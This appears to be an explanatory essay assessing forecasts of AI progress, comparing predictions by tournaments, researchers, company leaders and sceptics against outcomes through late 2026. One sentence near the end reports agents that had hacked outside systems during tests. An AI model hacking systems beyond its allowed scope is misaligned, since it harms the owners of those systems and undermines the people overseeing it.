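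But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answers are forecasts of a vote, so they don't reveal how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best estimate of its vote share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. Another expert could give the same answer because he is certain that progress will be moderate and expects 26% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid.

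Readers noticed the mistake, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its announcement. They now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Readers still can't tell what the participants believed, because one admitted that he had answered as though the question asked for a probability, and he was probably not alone.

Critics also objected that panellists had no option below the slow scenario, in which AI could complete about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could unload a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that the slow scenario covered slower outcomes too, because the question asked only for the closest match. He added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The answers are therefore hard to interpret, since people who disagreed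 about what AI could do in 2025 might choose the same scenario for opposite reasons.

The organisers chose the awkward format so they could score the answers. They can count votes in 2030 even if people still disagree about whether progress was rapid. When the panel made forecasts about artificial general intelligence in 2026, it instead gave the probability that most panellists would agree it exists. That is a real probability and can be scored, though it still depends on how well the future panel judges.

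### Why so many forecasts were too low

Outdated starting figures explain part of the error on revenue and perhaps on Cybench. They can't be the main cause everywhere, because some participants in AI Digest's survey saw an outdated score of 55% for SWE-bench Verified and the combined forecast was still too high.

Another possible cause is that benchmark scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they near the maximum. Suppose a year of progress multiplies a model's odds of solving a typical problem by four. Its score would then go from 6% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 94% in successive years. A forecaster who saw the rise from 6% to 20% and added another 14 points would predict 34%, but the next score would be 50%. If she used the same method after the rise from 50% to 80%, she would predict a perfect score instead of 94%.

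AI Digest's results partly fit this pattern. Forecasts were too low on OSWorld and Cybench, which started at 24.5% and 35%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which was already above 70%. But many forecasters knew about S-shaped curves, and some gave the steep middle section as their reason for expecting so much on SWE-bench Verified. Hypermind's forecasters expected progress on MATH to accelerate, but later than it did. Their forecasts rose from 12.7% in 2022 to 21%, 31% and then 52% in 2025.

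Forecasters' intervals were clearly too narrow in 2022, which made their errors worse. By 2025 this problem had mostly gone from benchmark forecasts. Participants in AI Digest's survey could give an 80% interval for each answer, and about a third did. Between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result, depending on the benchmark, compared with only 58% for revenue. Everyone was forecasting the same few results, so this isn't a full test of calibration, but it suggests that the remaining overconfidence was more about revenue than benchmark scores. Wider intervals would not have corrected medians that were too low.

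The largest misses probably came from new methods, first Minerva's in 2022 and then reinforcement learning on written reasoning, which arrived between the 2022 tournament and the Olympiad gold. After his first contest, Steinhardt allowed for such surprises by giving more probability to very high scores. The one-year forecasts for 2025 were easier in this respect, because o1 and o3 had already shown what the new training could do.

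## Dated predictions by AI company leaders, independent forecasters and sceptics

Some researchers, company leaders and critics published reasons with their dated predictions, which can help readers see where the reasoning failed if a prediction is wrong. A tournament's median forecast doesn't include reasons. Most of these people predicted some combination of rising test scores, models doing whole jobs, and rapid economic change. Each prediction needs its own evidence, because models with high test scores had often produced small gains at work.

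### Cotra's compute model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

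Nobody knew how much computation that was, so Cotra used reference points from biology. A human brain may perform about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, and the nervous systems of all our ancestors may have performed about 10⁴¹. She gave the most weight to estimates between these extremes, which started from a neural network about as powerful as a brain and extrapolated how much training it would need. She also assumed that chips would get cheaper, that companies would spend more, and that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years. Her median date was about 2050.

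The assumption about how fast training methods would improve was much too cautious. Suppose a system would take 10³³ operations to train with the methods of 2020. If the number of operations needed halves every two and a half years, it falls 16-fold by 2030, to about 6 × 10³¹. That is 300 times the largest training run that Epoch AI later judged feasible by 2030. If it halves every eight months, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, it falls about 33,000-fold, to 3 × 10²⁸, which is below Epoch AI's limit.

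Cotra had little evidence for her estimate of how quickly the compute needed for a given task would fall. The main study available found that the compute needed for image recognition had halved every 16 months, and she chose a slower rate. Some readers suspect that if this rate had produced an alarming date, she would have adjusted another input until the date looked respectable. That suspicion is hard to disprove for any model with so many uncertain inputs, but anyone can replace a wrong number in hers and recalculate the date.

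Ajeya Cotra revised her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Her median for transformative AI moved to about 2040, and her probability for 2036 rose from about 15% to 35%. She had lowered her threshold for what counted as transformative, reasoning that AI able to automate AI research would soon lead to the other capabilities. She attributed most of the change to further thought and discussion, not to events.

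### Kokotajlo's story of 2022 to 2026

The best-known successful forecast from before ChatGPT was Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 looks like*. Kokotajlo was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk and later worked at OpenAI. He imagined 2022 in detail, then assumed all of that had happened and imagined 2023, and so on to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

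In the story, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022, and public excitement becomes "insane" in 2023. By 2025, developers care more about letting models run longer in "bureaucracies" before they answer than about making them bigger. A bureaucracy is several runs of a model that write notes for one another and check one another's work, much like the scaffolds of later agents. In 2026, AI assistants become useful for serious work, but economic growth hasn't sped up.

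An outside reader graded the story's claims for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025). Across the three years, the reader judged 19 claims correct, 9 partly correct and 7 wrong. One of the most impressive was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. xAI's Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵. The totals are rough because the reader spent only about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition. Claims about technology seemed more accurate than claims about society.

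Several predictions in Kokotajlo's story were wrong. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He thought chatbots' growth would slow that year, but ChatGPT's weekly users tripled. The story has AI propaganda splitting the internet into separate political territories by 2026. In an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo conceded that he was probably wrong about this, though he thinks the effect of bots on opinion is hard to measure. He also expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that AI first beat people at Diplomacy in 2022, three years before the date in the story.

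Kokotajlo told Collier that he had simply asked at each stage what the obvious next step was, and that he was partly lucky with the exact years. His method worked best where one technical step made the next possible, which was not the case for politics or factory construction.

### Three essays of 2024

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning models that could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He based this on growth in training compute and in the efficiency of methods, each about threefold a year, or tenfold together. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, and expected a jump of similar size by 2027, with further gains from turning chatbots into agents. He argued that hundreds of millions of copies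 of AGI models could then do AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a vaguer date in *The Intelligence Age* that September. He thought superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", basing this on deep learning's predictable improvement with scale. Two thousand days from the essay's publication is early 2030 and three thousand is late 2032, so the forecast is not yet due. "Few" could also mean a later date.

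In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone for days or weeks, and would run as millions of copies. He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He expected it to speed up biology about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Even an AI that thought much faster than people would be held back because experiments must wait for cells to grow, some data do not exist, and laws and habits slow people down.

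### The argument for fast progress

The forecasters disagreed about dates, but their arguments share four premises:

1. Training compute and the efficiency of methods will keep growing at about their recent rates.
2. That growth will keep raising models' scores and adding new abilities.
3. Models with high enough scores, given tools and time to reason, will do whole jobs, including AI research.
4. Once AI does AI research, progress will speed up again and the economy will change quickly.

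Compute and efficiency have kept growing, but in different proportions from those Aschenbrenner used. Better methods contributed more than he expected, and Anthropic reached the frontier with far smaller training runs than his trend implied. His forecast depended more on total growth than on how much each factor contributed, so this error had little effect on its accuracy.

The evidence on scores and abilities is the strongest part of the case. By late 2026 AI had gone beyond exam questions to the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard to explain as better test-taking. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of its most expensive computing per problem.

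Automating a whole job is harder than automating single tasks. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed at most of its researchers' longer tasks, and a job also includes deciding which tasks are worth doing. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, overlooked this difference in 2016 when he predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion column, quotes his explanation from a June 2026 interview. He had based his picture of the profession on a former student who disliked people and only read scans, but most radiologists do much more. He had also assumed that the number of scans was fixed, but cheaper readings led hospitals to order more. Because of these two errors, the forecast would have been wrong even if image recognition had been better.

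Some evidence, including METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, already supports the idea that AI is speeding up its own development, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI's work. No comparable acceleration has appeared in the economy as a whole. That counts against anyone who expected one by 2026, though neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei had committed to that.

### Marcus, LeCun, and Narayanan and Kapoor

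Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, and opened it with Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists. He argued that neural networks suit work where rough answers will do, and that scaling laws are only observed trends, like Moore's law, which once predicted the speed of computer chips. Researchers at Google had found that larger models became fluent faster than they became truthful. Marcus proposed combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, like those used in calculators and databases.

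Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had a different objection. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he argued that a machine needs a model of how the world works, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. He doubted that text could provide one. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 20 million bytes a second through the eyes:

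16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This is more than 50 times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text that LeCun took as a typical training set for a large language model. The comparison overstates how much information a child learns from, because most of what the eye sees is nearly identical to what it saw a moment earlier. LeCun also argued that a model producing one token after another must drift away from the right answer. This argument, like the similar one about long multiplication, assumes that the model rarely corrects its mistakes.

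Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in *AI scaling myths* (June 2024) that there was virtually no chance of scaling alone leading to AGI. They pointed out that a falling loss does not show which abilities will appear. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they expected the full economic benefits of AI to take decades. They compared AI to electricity, which took about 40 years to benefit factories fully because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it.

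### The argument for slower progress

These critics do not all accept the same premises, but a combined version runs as follows:

1. A network trained to predict text learns patterns that often fail, so it will keep making basic errors of fact and reasoning.
2. Scaling laws are trends, and the benefits of scale will run down.
3. Machines that do whole jobs reliably will therefore need a different design.
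4. Even capable machines will change the economy slowly, because people have to reorganise work around them.

In 2026, models still make basic errors and invent facts. But these errors support much weaker conclusions than critics drew from them, because a system can make errors that no child would and also prove theorems that no mathematician could. In January 2022, LeCun made a precise, testable prediction that even a hypothetical "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within the year, the model behind the first ChatGPT could correctly say that the object would move.

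The benefits of larger pre-training runs weakened in 2024, as Marcus had expected, but they later recovered, and other kinds of training sustained progress in the meantime. His claim also narrowed. The title of his 2022 essay was about deep learning as a whole, while a February 2025 column, listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, is about the failure of "pure scaling" to produce AGI. The narrower claim is easier to defend because the leading models combine scale with new kinds of training and with tools, but few of o1's developers would have disputed it.

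These changes satisfy some sceptics' calls for a different design better than others'. Models now run programs and write proofs that a small rule-based checker confirms, which resembles the hybrid Marcus called for. But they are still large neural networks that produce tokens one at a time. In January 2025, LeCun predicted that developers would abandon this design within three to five years. His objection to it remains much stronger for work in the physical world than for mathematics, because models have far less data for physical work and no proof checker.

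Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about the economy has held up best so far. In Denmark, chatbots had no measurable average effect on pay after two years, and economic growth has not surged. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, also points to companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. Such cases show that some managers misjudged the technology, but they don't show how common the mistake is. The revenue figures are evidence against the premise. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, so customers were buying AI far sooner than factories bought electric motors. A decades-long transition is still possible, but two years of small effects are only weak evidence for it.

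### How the international report described the split

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) was meant to set out what scientists agreed on. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations backed it, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chaired it. The 75 experts who contributed could not agree on how fast AI would advance. Some thought developers could get most of the way to human abilities by scaling and refining current methods. Others thought this would run into limits that only new breakthroughs could remove.

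The full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. It described slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress as possible, each with some expert support and evidence. OpenAI announced o3 after the text was finished, so Bengio added a note that progress might stay fast or even accelerate.

That account represented the range of opinion fairly, but it gave no probabilities, so no outcome could contradict it. The interim version did include one testable claim, that if trends continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times the training compute of the largest 2023 models by the end of 2026. With GPT-4 as the baseline, that means roughly 10²⁷ operations or more, but developers don't publish the figures needed to check the claim.

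### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. On money alone, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. In early 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

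A panel of judges will decide whether AI could do each task with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's effort, even if nobody has built a product for it. The judges have not ruled on any task, so the right-hand column below is only an assessment based on the evidence so far.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and its plot twists, and know when to laugh | Unproven |
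| Answer questions about a new novel, reading between the lines | Probably within reach |
| Write obituaries of New York Times quality with no invented facts | Unproven |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Not met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Probably within reach |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Unproven |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | Not met |
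| Write Oscar-level screenplays | Not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level discoveries | Arguable |
| Turn published proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably within reach |

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" on 2 September. That now looks too low. The Riemann proof came two months later, and its computer-checked form shows that AI can handle very long formal arguments. The bet's test is broader, since the program must convert all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, but the papers may cite only results that existing formal libraries already contain or can easily add.

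A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a very strong candidate for the scientific discovery task if the judges count mathematics. If they require a discovery about nature, Brundage needs a different one. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz cites a survey in which 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, though they are hardly neutral.

Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two of the tasks. Books and screenplays look furthest away, and if AI fails at both, it must succeed at all the rest, including the obituaries and the bug-free code, where one error can spoil an otherwise good result. Marcus is therefore still more likely to win. A win for him would not show that AI had progressed slowly, because the list mixes things most adults can do with things very few people ever manage.

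### Deadlines that have passed

In 2022 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged him to bet on it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and an investor raised the offer, as Marcus describes in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk didn't reply. At the end of 2025 the best models still failed at many ordinary tasks, so the forecast was wrong. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

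Amodei's shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the head of Anthropic's Claude Code put the share of the company's code written by AI at "pretty much 100%". Anthropic was not typical, so Amodei was right about his own company but too early about the rest of the industry. Also in January 2026, he said AI was 6 to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish. With a few weeks left, this looks unlikely to happen in time, and writing code has turned out to be a smaller part of the job than his first forecast implied.

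In 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet against fast AI progress in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered even odds that at most one of a list of milestones would arrive before 2026. The list included a score above 90% on MATH without a calculator, which o1 reached in September 2024, and a robot that could unload a dishwasher at close to human speed. Both men later thought they would probably lose, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

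In March 2024 Marcus predicted that the year would end with seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, price wars, no reliable cure for invented facts and no massive advance. Most of this happened, but o1 and o3 proved him wrong about the lack of a massive advance. In 2025 he dismissed a forecast about mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy", but the kind of advance Schmidt had forecast came about a year later.

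Several forecasts of AGI cannot be tested because the term has no fixed meaning. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing progress towards AGI as "70 to 80% there". Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had said that AGI already existed, but by AGI he meant an agent that could create one briefly popular app. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports a similar claim that we have reached the "singularity", the point at which people can no longer predict or control technology. Musk's evidence was solved mathematics problems and agents that had hacked outside systems. A computer scientist at Cambridge replied that the hacking showed poor security around the tests.

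### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments that leaders expected in 6 months typically took 6 to 18 months.

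His own forecasts were better than most. They were still far too low on two benchmarks:

| | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours | On track in October |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, per year | $225 billion | Probably too high |

Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. He attributed his errors to two habits. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also raised low scores by adding points when he should have multiplied the scores. This treated a rise from 2% to 4% as smaller than one from 10% to 20%, though both are doublings.

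*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, did well in the comparison, although many readers had thought it extreme. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, so a step it places a year after its start would take about 13 to 17 months. In February 2026 its authors had estimated about two-thirds. Revenue was higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

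Todd's ranking depends on the period it covers. AI progressed unusually fast between March 2025 and October 2026, so anyone inclined to expect fast progress looks skilful. If the same method were applied to driverless cars and medical jobs over the ten years after Hinton's radiology forecast, it would have favoured cautious people. Todd's ranking also relies heavily on mathematics and programming, where scores rose most. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, by contrast, Epoch AI judged that the median forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little change in employment and economic growth by 2026.

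### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra chose five kinds of task and made two predictions for each. One was something she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and the other something harder that she put at about 20%. She reviewed them in August, in Planned Obsolescence:

| Kind of task | Easier version (80%) | Harder version (20%) |
|---|---|---|
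| Playing games | Finish Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: met | Match a strong player at Slay the Spire 2: not met |
| Organising events | Children's party for 20: unclear | Wedding for 100: not met |
| Making films | Coherent 4-minute video: close | Festival-style film of over 10 minutes: not met |
| Designing games | Simple two-hour story game: probably met | Excellent ten-hour text game: not met |
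| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: met | Paper fit for a top journal: ambiguous |

She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied that about five of the ten would be met by the end of December (four easier ones and one harder one), or about three by mid-August if they arrived evenly through the year. She had four, counting the story game and the mathematics paper. That agrees with the lower end of her estimate, but three and four differ by only one task, and the result depends on how she counted the tasks she was unsure about.

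Cotra listed further reasons for caution. She picked tasks that were easy to specify, which probably also made them easier for AI, and people she respected had already told her that the predictions were too bullish. She also left much of the scoring to two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT Sol. On the party task, Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised one without anyone reporting it. Sol's answer was that it hadn't happened, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's. Organising a wedding is the most revealing failure, because it takes weeks of dealing with people who change their minds, and agents that can prove theorems still can't be trusted to do that.

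### Grading one's own forecasts

The annual State of AI Report (2026) grades its own predictions, so its organisers decide what counts as close enough. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits get half credit. This choice matters more for the ten predictions made in 2025, of which two were hits and five were partial hits. The organisers publish a reason for every verdict and warn readers to be suspicious of the partial ones.

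The State of AI Report's most common forecasting mistake was timing. Its 2023 edition predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. The prediction was graded a miss when the year ended, though it later came true. Holding predictions to a deadline is useful because, without one, forecasters can always claim that a failed prediction will still come true, as can sceptics who predict that progress will stall.

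A forecaster's broad summary of their own record is even weaker evidence. In the author's note on one of his essays, Marcus wrote that nearly all of his predictions since 2001 "have held true". Readers can't check this without a full list of the predictions, including any that failed. His bet with Brundage is better evidence because both men agreed on the tasks in advance and neither is the judge.

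Choosing which forecasters to remember creates a similar problem. If 50 people each make ten predictions with an even chance of coming true, there is a 42% chance that at least one person gets nine or more right by luck alone, and that is the person people will remember. Kokotajlo's record is harder to attribute to luck, because many of his claims were detailed and unlikely in 2021. He also invited anyone who thought they could have done better to produce a similarly detailed story they had written that year.
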